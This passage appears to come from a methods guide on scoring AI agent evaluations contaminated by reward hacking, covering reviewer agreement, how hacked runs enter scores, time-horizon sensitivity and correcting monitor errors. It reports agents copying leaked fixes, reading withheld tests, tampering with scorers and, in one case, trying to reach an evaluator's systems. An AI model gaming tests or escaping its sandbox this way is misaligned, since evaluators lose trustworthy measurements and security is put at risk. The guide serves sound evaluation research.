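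*Hippo* (2026), which had two people check a judge's labels on 200 agent transcripts, acknowledges this problem. It drew equal numbers from each of the judge's two labels and warns that its figures don't correct for that. The two people had a kappa of 0.95 with each other, and the judge had a kappa of 0.89 against the labels they agreed on. *Hippo* left out five transcripts on which the people disagreed and one that was inconclusive. Leaving out six of 200 makes little difference, but the eight unresolved runs in Luo and colleagues' check were a fifth of their sample. Analysts should report the judge's agreement with each person on unresolved runs, because a judge will usually look better without the hard cases.

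The sample size needed depends on how rare disqualification is. If the true kappa is about 0.7, estimating it to within 0.1 takes roughly 200 passes when reviewers disqualify half of them, and about 570 when they disqualify a tenth. Published minimums can be much lower because they are set to meet a less demanding standard. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found that weighted kappa is valid with as few as 20 to 100 cases, depending on the number of points on the scale, but a valid estimate can still be too imprecise to use.

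The sample should include every agent and every kind of task, with enough runs from each to reveal a problem like Gemini 3 Flash's in *BAITBENCH*. Reviewers should not have seen these runs during their training. The analyst should calculate agreement on conduct separately from agreement on whether the pass counts. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that automated judges agreed less with people about how an agent had worked than about whether it had succeeded.

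### When agreement is poor

The analyst should first check the counts to see whether reviewers disagree often or one label is just rare. If the label is just rare, the remedy is a larger sample with more suspected hacks, weighted as above. Switching to AC1 would produce a higher score without adding evidence.

If the disagreements are real, having each reviewer judge some runs twice helps locate the cause. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) gave annotators some questions twice to check their consistency, and the specimen charter does the same with a tenth of decided runs. Reviewers who agree with themselves but not with each other are probably reading the rule differently, while those who contradict their own earlier rulings may need better evidence or more time.

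If most disagreements go the same way, the reviewers should discuss where the threshold lies, using examples close to it. If the disagreements are concentrated in one task, that suggests the task sheet is at fault. On *BAITBENCH*'s coin-flip task, for instance, a stated allowance for luck would probably have settled many of the disputes. Once the committee has amended the rule, the analyst should measure agreement on new runs, because agreement on the runs just discussed would mostly reflect the reviewers' memory of the discussion.

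*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers* used the lower of its two annotators' scores as the truth on one measure, where their kappa was only 0.46, to "rule out this subjectivity". This standard is consistent, but it means the harsher annotator's score is always the one that counts when the two disagree. If Luo and colleagues had done the same, 38 of their 39 passes would have counted as unearned, compared with 33 if they had always followed the milder annotator.

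Some disagreement will remain after the committee has clarified the rule and gathered the missing evidence. Dropping the contested runs would raise kappa only by removing the cases on which competent people disagree.

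## Deciding how a disqualified run enters the score

Even after every reviewer agrees on which runs to disqualify, an analyst still has to decide how to score them. The analyst can count a disqualified run as a failure, count it as a success, drop it, or close the loophole and run the task again. When an agent hacks often, this choice can change the score more than any dispute over individual runs.

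### Four scores from ten tasks

Suppose an agent attempts ten hard tasks once each. It solves two properly, hacks five and fails three.

| What the analyst does with the five hacks | Question the score answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | How often does the agent solve a task by permitted means when shortcuts are available? | 20% |
| Counts them as successes | How often does the agent get a pass by any means? | 70% |
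| Drops them | How often does the agent succeed in the runs where it doesn't hack? | 40% (two of five) |
| Closes the loopholes and reruns the tasks | How often would the agent solve a task if the shortcuts weren't there? | 20% to 70% |

Assuming the other five results stand, the score stays at 20% if the agent fails all five reruns and reaches 70% if it solves them all. But the other results may also change in the fixed environment. An agent that failed may have wasted its time on a shortcut that didn't work, and closing a loophole can remove something that honest runs relied on, such as online documentation. If the budget allows, rerunning all ten tasks is better than mixing results from two environments.

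Counting a hack as a failure may understate what the agent can do, because it might have solved the task without the shortcut. In the Cursor audit that Jain reports, Opus 4.8 Max still scored 73.0% on SWE-Bench Pro after Cursor closed the leaks. Counting its retrieved fixes as failures in the original runs would have given a score of about 32%, while excluding those tasks would have given about 71%. If its results on the other tasks did not change, the model passed roughly three-quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had previously looked up.

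### Estimands in clinical trials

Drug trials have a similar problem when a patient stops taking the drug or needs another medicine, and statisticians must decide how to count that patient's result. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1), calls these intercurrent events, meaning events after treatment starts that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. Under E9(R1), researchers should define the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, before they design the trial. The definition covers the treatments, patients, outcome and summary statistic, and it must state how intercurrent events are taken into account.

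A reward hack fits this description well, because it happens during the run and changes what a pass means. Three of the strategies in E9(R1) correspond to ways of scoring it. A composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome, for example by counting a patient who stops a drug because of its toxicity as a treatment failure. Counting hacks as failures does the same. A treatment-policy strategy uses the patient's result whether or not the event occurred, which corresponds to counting hacks as successes. A hypothetical strategy estimates what the result would have been without the event, and one can attempt this by rerunning the task with the loophole closed.

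In its E9(R1) guidance, the FDA warns that a hypothetical scenario must be spelled out. "If the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medicine was unavailable or that the patient didn't need it. "If the agent had not hacked" is just as vague. It could mean that the loophole was closed, that a warning deterred the agent, or that the agent had no inclination to look for shortcuts. An evaluator can close the loophole or add a warning, but can't remove the inclination without changing the model. In *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) similarly object that E9(R1) allows scenarios that could never occur in practice and whose effects nobody can validly estimate.

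The analogy with drug trials is imperfect. A treatment-policy result can predict what will happen to patients in ordinary care because they also take extra medicines. Many hacks depend on a flaw in the test, so a score that counts them as successes may predict nothing about performance outside it. The composite strategy also fits imperfectly, because the FDA wants a failure score to reflect a real lack of benefit to the patient. Being unable to tolerate a drug is decent evidence of that, but a hack may show only that the agent found something easier than the task.

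The hypothetical strategy is easier to apply to agents than to patients. A patient can't be treated again from the beginning, so statisticians have to infer the missing result under strong assumptions. An evaluator can restore the environment and rerun the agent with no memory of its first attempt. The new run still can't show how the original would have ended. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) points out that an intervention can change an agent's later actions and the environment it then encounters. Reruns therefore estimate a success rate, and several per task give a better estimate than one.

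Hernán and colleagues also object that E9(R1) considers intercurrent events before the treatments are fully specified. They want researchers to first write the protocol of the trial that would answer their question, because a departure can only be identified once there is a plan to depart from. For agents, the task sheet serves as that protocol.

### Why dropping hacks biases the score

Excluding hacked runs from the analysis is like analysing only the patients who followed the protocol, a common mistake in clinical trials. The FDA's guidance says that such results might be severely biased. Hernán and colleagues explain that the effect among people who followed the protocol is not the effect there would have been if everyone had followed it. In the ten-task example, the agent succeeded on 40% of the tasks it didn't hack, but its success rate on all ten without shortcuts may be quite different.

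The bias can be large when hacks cluster on hard tasks. If the example also included ten easy tasks, of which the agent solved nine properly and failed one, dropping the five hacks would leave 11 successes in 15 runs, or 73%. If the agent would have solved the hacked tasks without shortcuts at the same 40% rate as the other hard ones, the right score would be 13 out of 20, or 65%. Dropping the hacks would then overstate the score by eight points because fewer hard tasks remain in the average.

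The analyst can correct for this by calculating the rates for easy and hard tasks separately and weighting them by the original number of tasks in each group, which gives 65% again. But if the agent hacked exactly the tasks it couldn't solve, the right score is 11 out of 20, or 55%, and the analyst can't discover that by reweighting the remaining runs. Sometimes there are no runs left to reweight. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data left for several informative long tasks.

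Dropping disqualified runs can also bias a score downwards, for instance if the easy tasks are the ones with leaked answers. CAISI found that several models had exploited loopholes in the same few CVE-Bench tasks, so the direction of the bias may depend on which tasks have flaws. In Cursor's case, dropping the hacks would have given a score within two points of the rerun's, but nobody could have known that before the rerun.

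It makes sense to drop a broken task for every agent. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British institute AISI, describes a security task that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat so persistently that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. Neither a success nor a failure on that task would be much evidence of how well the model can solve security puzzles.

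### Scale AI's violation rates

Scale AI's data show how much the treatment of disqualified runs can matter in a real comparison. Luo and colleagues calculated each model's violation rate on SWE-Bench Pro as a share of the matched tasks it passed. The table gives that rate for four models and the score each would get on its full set of tasks if runs with violations counted as successes, counted as failures or were dropped.

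| Model | Matched passes with a violation | Violations as successes | Violations as failures | Violations dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 36 of 49 (73%) | 74% (52 of 70) | 19% (13 of 70) | 42% (13 of 31) |
| Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 (11%) | 51% (36 of 70) | 46% (32 of 70) | 48% (32 of 66) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 (68%) | 100% (104 of 104) | 32% (33 of 104) | 100% (33 of 33) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 (0%) | 92% (96 of 104) | 92% (96 of 104) | 92% (96 of 104) |

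Fable 5 beats its successor by 23 points if violations count as successes and loses by 27 if they count as failures. GPT-5.6 Sol gets a perfect score when its violations are dropped, because it had no failures. These scores are more useful for comparing ways of counting violations than for judging the models. GPT-5.1 Codex also passed all 104 of the OpenAI models' tasks, which suggests the sample favoured tasks those models could pass.

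Each model's violation rate covers only the tasks it passed, so if a newer model stops hacking a task and fails it, the task drops out of that model's rate. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the matched tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had hacked 12 of those 13. Luo and colleagues recalculated Fable 5's rate on the 36 tasks that both models had passed. It was 67%, so the changing denominator explains only about seven points of the 62-point drop. It matters even less for the OpenAI pair, since GPT-6 Astra passed only eight fewer tasks but had 71 fewer violations.

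In the same figures, Fable 5.1 passed 24 of the 36 matched tasks that Fable 5 had hacked. It had only four violations in total, so it passed at least 20 of those tasks without a violation. If Fable 5 is roughly as capable, counting all its hacks as failures greatly understates what it can do. Fable 5 also hacked a larger share of the tasks that Fable 5.1 failed (12 of 13) than of those it passed (24 of 36). This is consistent with hacks clustering on harder tasks, though the numbers are small.

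Luo and colleagues don't attribute the drop in violations to better alignment in the newer models, because the agents' configurations gave them different access to project histories and the web. Most of the drop was in the use of leaked solutions and hidden tests, which depends directly on that access. Across the study's five benchmarks, these violations fell from 33 for Fable 5 to seven for Fable 5.1, and from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol to one for GPT-6 Astra.

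Earlier models had lower rates on SWE-Bench Pro (24% for Opus 4.7 and 2% for GPT-5.1 Codex), so violations rose steeply before they fell. On the other four benchmarks, no model's rate exceeded 13%. A high rate on SWE-Bench Pro therefore reflects a model's behavior in one leaky environment and is much weaker evidence of how often it would hack elsewhere.

### Closing the loophole and running the task again

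A rerun is useful only if the repair works. Luo and colleagues followed three tasks, two from SWE-Bench Pro and one from Agents' Last Exam, through repair and retesting.

In one SWE-Bench Pro task, Opus 4.7 found the fix in the project's history and copied it. A human-written repair to the task and an automated one both removed the fix from the agent's environment. The task's configuration file also identified the fix, but in a field that the testing software ignores, so editing that field would have changed nothing. After either repair, the agent's recorded commands no longer retrieved the fix, and fresh runs solved the task legitimately.

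The task from Agents' Last Exam was to produce a digital description of an industrial robot. Three models had each downloaded a published description from a different source, so blocking those addresses would have left others open. The repair instead cut off all outside network access. Each model then had three new attempts, and only Fable 5 passed, in one of its attempts, after working out the joint positions from the supplied shapes. Counting the original hacks as failures would have suggested that none of the models could do the task, and counting them as successes would have suggested that all three could.

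The other SWE-Bench Pro task shows why replaying the recorded hack isn't enough. An early repair blocked the route the agent had taken through the project's history, so the replayed hack failed, as intended. But a copy of the withheld test was still readable elsewhere in the environment, and an agent read it in one of seven fresh attempts. Luo and colleagues removed the copy and ran the task again with two models. Neither model reached the protected material in any attempt, and one attempt passed legitimately.

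Luo and colleagues judged the new passes using the same standard and model judges as for the original ones, and found every pass after the final repairs legitimate. If a repair stops the hack but no agent then passes legitimately, they report the task as sealed but not yet ready for reuse, since the repair may have made it unsolvable.

Three tasks show that a repair can fail in this way, but not how often. A handful of clean runs is also weak evidence that a repair has worked. If one attempt in seven would find a remaining route, there is a 63% chance that three attempts would all miss it, and an evaluator needs about 20 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar repairs, which hide the project's history and block GitHub's addresses, and warns that they may not be comprehensive.

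A repair can also make the task harder for honest agents. A good check is to compare the scores of a model that rarely hacks before and after the repair. In Cursor's tests, Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on each benchmark when Cursor closed the leaks, so the restrictions themselves probably made the tasks little harder. Cursor still let agents install software packages, which many of the tasks require.

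The evaluator should set the number of reruns beforehand and give every agent the same number, because repeating a task until the agent passes legitimately would inflate its score. The charter should also say whether any new hack counts as a failure or leads to another repair.

If an agent tampered only with the scoring, the analyst doesn't need to rerun the task and can instead score the existing work with a clean copy of the scorer, much as Atinafu and Cohen did with their trusted calculation. The new score credits the agent for the work it did, but it may understate the agent's ability, because an agent that has secured a high score by tampering has little reason to keep working.

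### Telling the agent not to cheat

Adding a warning and running the task again takes less work than repairing the environment, but it doesn't work reliably. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a reproduction of METR's tests of o3 that included two warnings on a task where the model had to train another model. Telling o3 that it couldn't just copy the reference model made no difference, but telling it that any attempt at cheating would mean disqualification materially reduced the hacking. This was an informal test of an old model, but it shows that the wording can matter. Other instructions can increase hacking attempts, as Jain notes happened when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

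A warning also changes what the score measures. If the loophole is closed, the score depends mainly on whether the agent can do the work, but if it stays open with a warning, the score also depends on whether the agent obeys. Two equally able agents could get different scores because only one responds to the threat of disqualification. A cautious agent might also leave permitted tools unused to avoid breaking the rule, which would make it look less able than it is.

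The score from runs with a warning is the right one for a user who will give the agent the same warning. When the goal is to measure ability and nobody can close the loophole, a warning is worth trying because it may lead the agent to make an honest attempt. Reviewers still have to check the new passes, and every agent should get the same wording on every task.

### Which treatment to use

*Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (2025) notes that different ways of handling intercurrent events are likely to serve different stakeholders. This also applies to agent evaluations, so the charter should state how the headline score treats disqualified runs and what purpose that treatment serves.

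The best way to rank models is to close the loopholes and rerun every model in the same environment. If that is too expensive, the evaluator should count hacks as failures, which keeps all the models on the same tasks and prevents developers from gaining when their models hack. The ranking will then partly reflect how readily each model takes shortcuts, and the evaluator should say so. Dropping hacked runs makes a ranking less reliable because each model is scored on a different set of tasks, and a model can raise its average by hacking tasks it would have failed.

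An evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous capability should start by counting hacks as successes, as METR did when it checked its conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If the score isn't well below the danger threshold, the evaluator should close the loopholes and give the model several attempts at each task, since failing once is weak evidence that it can't succeed. Even counting hacks as successes doesn't give a strict upper limit, because the agent might have succeeded in some failed runs if it hadn't put its effort into a shortcut.

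In a security evaluation, the hack may demonstrate the dangerous ability. AISI says the attempt to reach its systems could have succeeded if they had been less secure. An evaluator should investigate an attempt like that separately, however it scores the run.

To predict how useful an agent will be, the evaluator has to ask whether the shortcut would exist in the user's own work. A published fix wouldn't exist there, so the evaluator should remove it and rerun the task. Many companies do have weak tests, so the evaluator should leave those as they are and count any run that exploits them as a failure, since a customer would receive code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

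## Testing how far the estimate depends on contested runs

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

| How METR counted the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
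| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR endorsed none of these figures. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research work, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy.

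That was a reasonable judgement, but the evidence for it is weaker than a working measurement would have been. A trend can't show whether a particular model departs from it, and the other scores came from the developer and might also contain hacks.

The model's rank also depended on how cheating was scored. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos when cheating counted as failure. With cheating counted as success, its estimate of over 270 hours would have put it far ahead of both. Something similar may have happened with GPT-5.4, which METR added to its public results in April 2026. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives 5.7 hours with hacks counted as failures and 13 hours with hacks counted as successes, which would move the model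 from below Opus 4.6's 12 hours to above it. The article is labelled as AI-generated and attributes the figures to an unnamed observer, so its figures deserve less trust than METR's own.

### Why a few runs move a time horizon so far

METR's model gives the chance *p* that an agent completes a task that takes a person *t* hours:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the time horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the horizon gives

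h = t × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

Suppose the slope β is 0.6 and the agent passes 45% of its runs on 16-hour tasks. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are 0.82, and the horizon is 16 × 0.82^(1/0.6), or about 11 hours. If the agent passes 80% of those runs instead, the odds are 4 and the horizon is about 161 hours. The odds rise about fivefold and the horizon about fourteenfold, because a shallow slope magnifies any change in the odds. With a slope of 1, the same change would move the horizon from about 13 hours to 64.

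A slope of 0.6 is realistic. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR gives figures for Opus 4.6 that imply a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, or a slope of roughly 0.6. If GPT-5.6 Sol's slope was similar, a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours would correspond to passing 45% of runs on 16-hour tasks, and a 50% horizon of 270 hours would correspond to passing 84%.

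A change of that size takes few runs. METR normally runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. If ten tasks took 16 hours, raising the success rate on them from 45% to 80% would take 21 more passes in 60 runs. When METR (2026) released this set of tasks in January, only 31 of them were eight hours or longer, and METR had measured how long people took on just five of those. No task in the set took more than 30 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours extrapolates to nine times the length of the longest task. In May, a month before the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

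The March note estimates how much other choices matter. For recent models, reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to about seven hours. Correcting for errors in the human completion times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. The choice of tasks mattered most, often changing the horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

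METR found that reasonable modelling choices generally kept the estimate within its confidence interval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, changing how cheating was treated moved the estimate by a factor of more than 20, far outside the interval of 5 to 40 hours. Some of that factor comes from the lack of longer tasks, which would probably also make the model's horizon more sensitive to the choice of curve.

### Bounds and tipping points

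The simplest way to show how much a score depends on contested runs is to calculate it twice, once counting them all as successes and once counting them all as failures. In an invented evaluation, an agent makes 200 runs, five at each of 40 tasks. The scorer passes 120 of them. The adjudicators accept 100 of those passes, disqualify 12 as clear hacks and leave eight contested. Disqualified runs count as failures.

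If none of the eight contested runs count, the success rate is 100/200, or 50%. If all eight count, it is 108/200, or 54%. These are the bounds on the score. Without any adjudication, it would have been 120/200, or 60%, which shows how much the adjudication as a whole changed the result. That figure lies outside the bounds because it includes 12 clear hacks that nobody thinks were legitimate.

Whether a four-point range matters depends on what the evaluator has to decide. The contested runs make no difference to a customer who will use any agent that scores above 40%, but they determine whether this agent beats a rival at 52%. The tipping point is the number of contested runs that would have to count as passes for the conclusion to change. Four would bring the agent level with its rival at 104 passes, so it leads only if at least five of the eight count.

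If each of the eight contested runs independently had an even chance of being legitimate, the probability that at least five would count would be 36%, rising to 81% if each had a 70% chance.

But contested runs often depend on the same question. Suppose six of the eight depend on whether the agent was allowed to read leftover build files. If it was, at least six runs count and the agent leads; otherwise, at most two count and it trails. The ranking then depends on how that one rule is read, so the evaluator should settle that before asking anyone to reread eight transcripts.

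The same question may apply to the rival's runs. Suppose three of its 104 legitimate successes also relied on leftover build files. Comparing the agent's worst case with the rival's best would then apply a strict rule to the agent and a lenient one to the rival. Under the strict rule, the agent has 100 to 102 successes and the rival has 101, so they are nearly tied. Under the lenient rule, the agent has 106 to 108 and the rival has 104, so the agent is clearly ahead. Together, these results are better for the agent than the separate bounds suggest.

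### Which rulings matter most

Kappa measures how much reviewers agree, but not whether their disagreements fall on the runs that most affect the estimate. To find those runs, an analyst can reverse each ruling in turn, recalculate the estimate and rank the runs by how much it changes. The size of the change is the run's leverage. In a simple success rate over 200 runs, every ruling has a leverage of half a percentage point, but in a time horizon, leverage varies widely.

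Suppose the 40 tasks in the invented evaluation are split equally between lengths of 15 minutes, one hour, four hours and 16 hours, with 50 runs at each length. In order of length, the agent has 39, 30, 20 and 11 clearly legitimate successes. All 12 hacks and all eight contested runs are on the 16-hour tasks. Fitting METR's curve, without its weights for related tasks, gives the following results.

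| Passes counted as successes | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 clearly legitimate passes | 50% | 2 hours |
| Those and the eight contested runs | 54% | 3 hours |
| All 120 surface passes | 60% | 15 hours |

The success rate rises by ten points from the first row to the last, while the horizon grows more than sevenfold.

A single ruling can also change the estimate. With all 120 passes counted, the horizon is about 15 hours. Disqualifying one pass on a 16-hour task cuts it to 11.6 hours, while disqualifying one on a 15-minute task instead raises it to about 16 hours. The extra failure on an easy task makes the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length.

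METR found the same effect in real data. When it changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial drop, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of METR's longest tasks. An evaluator who marks hacks as failures to avoid overstating a model's ability could therefore end up overstating it if the hacks are on short tasks. The analyst has to refit the curve to find out which way the estimate moves.

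The number of similar tasks also affects how much a run can change the estimate. METR groups similar tasks into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A task in a family of its own gets four times the weight of a task in a family of 16, so a hack on it can distort the estimate more.

Checking contested runs one at a time can miss several that matter only together. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) addresses this problem for leaderboards that rank language models by people's preferences. It presents a fast approximate method for finding small sets of votes whose removal would change the top ranks. An analyst with eight contested runs can try all 256 combinations of rulings. With more runs, it makes sense to group the rulings that depend on the same question and reverse each group together.

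Evaluators can use leverage to decide which runs get an extra reviewer, but they have to avoid rereading only the runs that would move the score the way they want. If the analyst calculates leverage from task lengths and surface passes before the rulings start, the choice of runs can't depend on how the rulings came out.

### Correcting for a monitor's mistakes

An evaluator who can't review every flagged run may have to estimate the number of hacks from a monitor's flags. The evaluator can correct the total with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, provided they know how often the monitor raises false alarms and misses hacks.

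The formula uses two error rates. Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of hacks that the monitor flags. Specificity is the share of clean runs that it leaves alone. If the true share of hacks is *x*, the monitor flags

flagged share = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x),

and solving for *x* gives

x = (flagged share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 18 of the 120 surface passes, or 15%. The estimated share of hacks is (0.15 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 11.8%, which is about 14 passes. About 13 of the 18 flags are probably hacks and five are false alarms, and the monitor has probably missed one or two hacks. Treating every flag as a hack would give a success rate of 51%. The corrected rate is about 53%, which moves the agent from just behind its rival to just ahead.

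The same monitor can overestimate one model's hacking rate and underestimate another's. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured hacking rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 scenarios. At those rates, a monitor with the example's error rates would flag about 5.7% of the first model's runs and 58% of the second's.

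The correction's accuracy depends on how accurately the two error rates are estimated. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 5.3% of a group of pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The correction cut the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with no infections. Most of that uncertainty arose because the estimate of the test's specificity came from only 32 uninfected people. When hacks are rare, an evaluator similarly needs to check the monitor on many clean runs.

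Suppose the error rates in the invented evaluation came from 50 known hacks and 100 known clean passes. Edwards and colleagues' variance formula then gives a rough 95% interval of 3% to 21% for the share of hacks. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that intervals based on Rogan and Gladen's original approximation perform poorly, so resampling is a better choice for a published result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts the correction to model judges and suggests how to choose the cases for measuring the judges' errors to get a narrower interval.

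Some combinations of rates give impossible estimates. A monitor with a specificity of 0.95 should flag about 5% of passes even if none are hacks, so if it flags only 4%, the formula gives a negative number of hacks. This may be chance, or the monitor's error rates may be different on these runs. Setting the estimate to zero, a common remedy, hides the mismatch. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which people confirmed 23 defects but the judge flagged nothing, so no correction to the judge's count could recover them.

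The same study warns against mixing units. It measured how many kinds of defect its judge caught, but the correction needed the share of defective turns in a conversation. A similar mistake is possible with a monitor that reads long transcripts in chunks, because the share of suspicious chunks it catches is not the share of hacked runs it catches.

Applying a monitor's error rates from one model to another is even riskier. Suppose the monitor's sensitivity is 0.90 on an old model but 0.60 on a new one that hacks in less obvious ways. If it flags 15% of the new model's passes, using the old sensitivity gives an estimate that 11.8% of those passes are hacks, while the correct estimate is 18%. The correction lowers the estimated success rate from 53% to 49%.

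Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a comparison in which sharing error rates between models in this way made the corrected result confidently favour the worse model. The judges marked two models' answers to exam questions, and Fiedler measured each judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on the first model's answers but only 0.09 on the second's. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model and treating near ties with caution even when the judge's quality looks similar on both. These judges were not looking for hacks, but the quality of monitors that do is at least as likely to vary between models, because models hack in different ways.

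The correction also can't settle contested runs, because its error rates come from runs that reviewers have labeled as hacks or clean. If a strict reviewer and a lenient one label those runs differently, the same monitor will have different error rates under each set of labels. The analyst can repeat the correction with each set to see how much the estimate changes.

### What an ordinary confidence interval leaves out

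METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling. It randomly draws task families from the ones it used, allowing repeats, then tasks from each family, and then runs of each task. It fits the curve to each new dataset, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. The interval shows how much the estimate might have changed with a different selection of tasks and runs.

METR's rulings stay the same in every dataset, so a run marked as a hack counts as a failure wherever it appears. The interval of 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore depends on the assumption that cheating should count as failure, which is why it can exclude both other estimates.

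Contested runs still matter when the confidence interval is wide enough to make them seem unimportant, because adding tasks narrows the interval without resolving disagreement over how to score those runs. METR put Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and the METR researcher explaining the figure had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. When METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

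If the runs are independent, the ordinary 95% interval in the invented evaluation extends about seven points either side of the score. With ten times as many runs, it would shrink to about two points either side. But if 4% of runs remained contested, the bounds from counting them all as failures and all as successes would still be four points apart.

To include the uncertainty about rulings, the analyst can resample them together with the tasks:

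1. Draw tasks at random with repeats, keeping related tasks together, then draw runs within each task.
2. For each question about the rule that affects several runs, draw one answer and apply it to all of them.
3. For each remaining contested run, draw a ruling using the reviewers' average probability that the pass is legitimate.
4. Calculate the score, repeat several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results.

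Step 3 resembles what statisticians did with the rejected hospital stays in PARAGON-HF. If the analyst also corrects for a monitor's mistakes, each repetition should draw new values for the monitor's sensitivity and specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for reviews of scientific papers, resampling the papers and the judge's error rates together 10,000 times.

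Step 2 is easy to leave out, but it can matter more than step 3. If the eight contested runs are independent and each has an even chance of being legitimate, the interval widens only from ±6.9 points to ±7.1, but it widens to ±8.0 if all eight depend on one question.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found an even larger gap between the effects of random and shared errors in how long people take on METR's tasks. METR treats those times as exact. Allowing for random errors in them widened the intervals for the horizons by only 14%, but an error in the same direction on every task, as large as the typical difference between people, moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

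The growth rate of horizons was far steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the ratios between their horizons. Contested rulings affect some models more than others, so their effects can't be expected to cancel.

A combined interval doesn't show whether more runs or a clearer rule would narrow it. It also requires a probability for each answer to a question about the rule, and those probabilities may be little more than guesses. An evaluator should therefore also report the ordinary interval and the bounds.

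### A grid of defensible choices

How much contested rulings change a score can depend on the other choices behind it. In its note, METR tried a version of its curve that gives every model the same slope. That version predicted results on task families left out of the fitting better than the alternatives did, including METR's standard curve. The table repeats the invented evaluation with the slope fixed at 0.6.

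| Passes counted as successes | Horizon with a fitted slope | Horizon with the slope fixed at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 clearly legitimate passes | 2.0 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Those and the eight contested runs | 3.0 hours | 2.8 hours |
| All 120 surface passes | 15 hours | 4.5 hours |

When the hacks are excluded, changing the slope makes no difference. Changing how the hacks are treated multiplies the horizon by more than seven with one curve and by little more than two with the other. An analyst who started from the first row, which uses a fixed slope, and varied one choice at a time would miss the 15-hour result. The safest approach is to calculate the result for every combination of choices that a competent evaluator could defend.

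The difficult part is deciding which combinations belong in the grid. Each should estimate how often the agent succeeds legitimately. The bottom row measures something else, though it is useful as a check on the adjudication. Without that row, the horizon is between 2 and 3 hours whichever curve the analyst uses.

Checking fit to the data may not rule out much of the grid. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable models of time-horizon growth and found that they matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

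The analyst should look for the choices that reverse the conclusion and explain whether they are reasonable, rather than count how many combinations favor each agent. An agent may lead in five out of six combinations only because the analyst tried several lenient choices and one strict one. The charter should list the choices in the grid beforehand.

### When the bounds are too wide, or too pessimistic

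Bounds are too wide to be useful when their two ends would lead to different decisions and nobody can say which end is more likely. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, even the highest horizon left METR's conclusion about risk unchanged. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the results ran from 11 hours, about the level of an existing model, to 270 hours, far beyond the longest task. METR was right not to pick a number in between, because an average would have looked more precise without resting on any better evidence.

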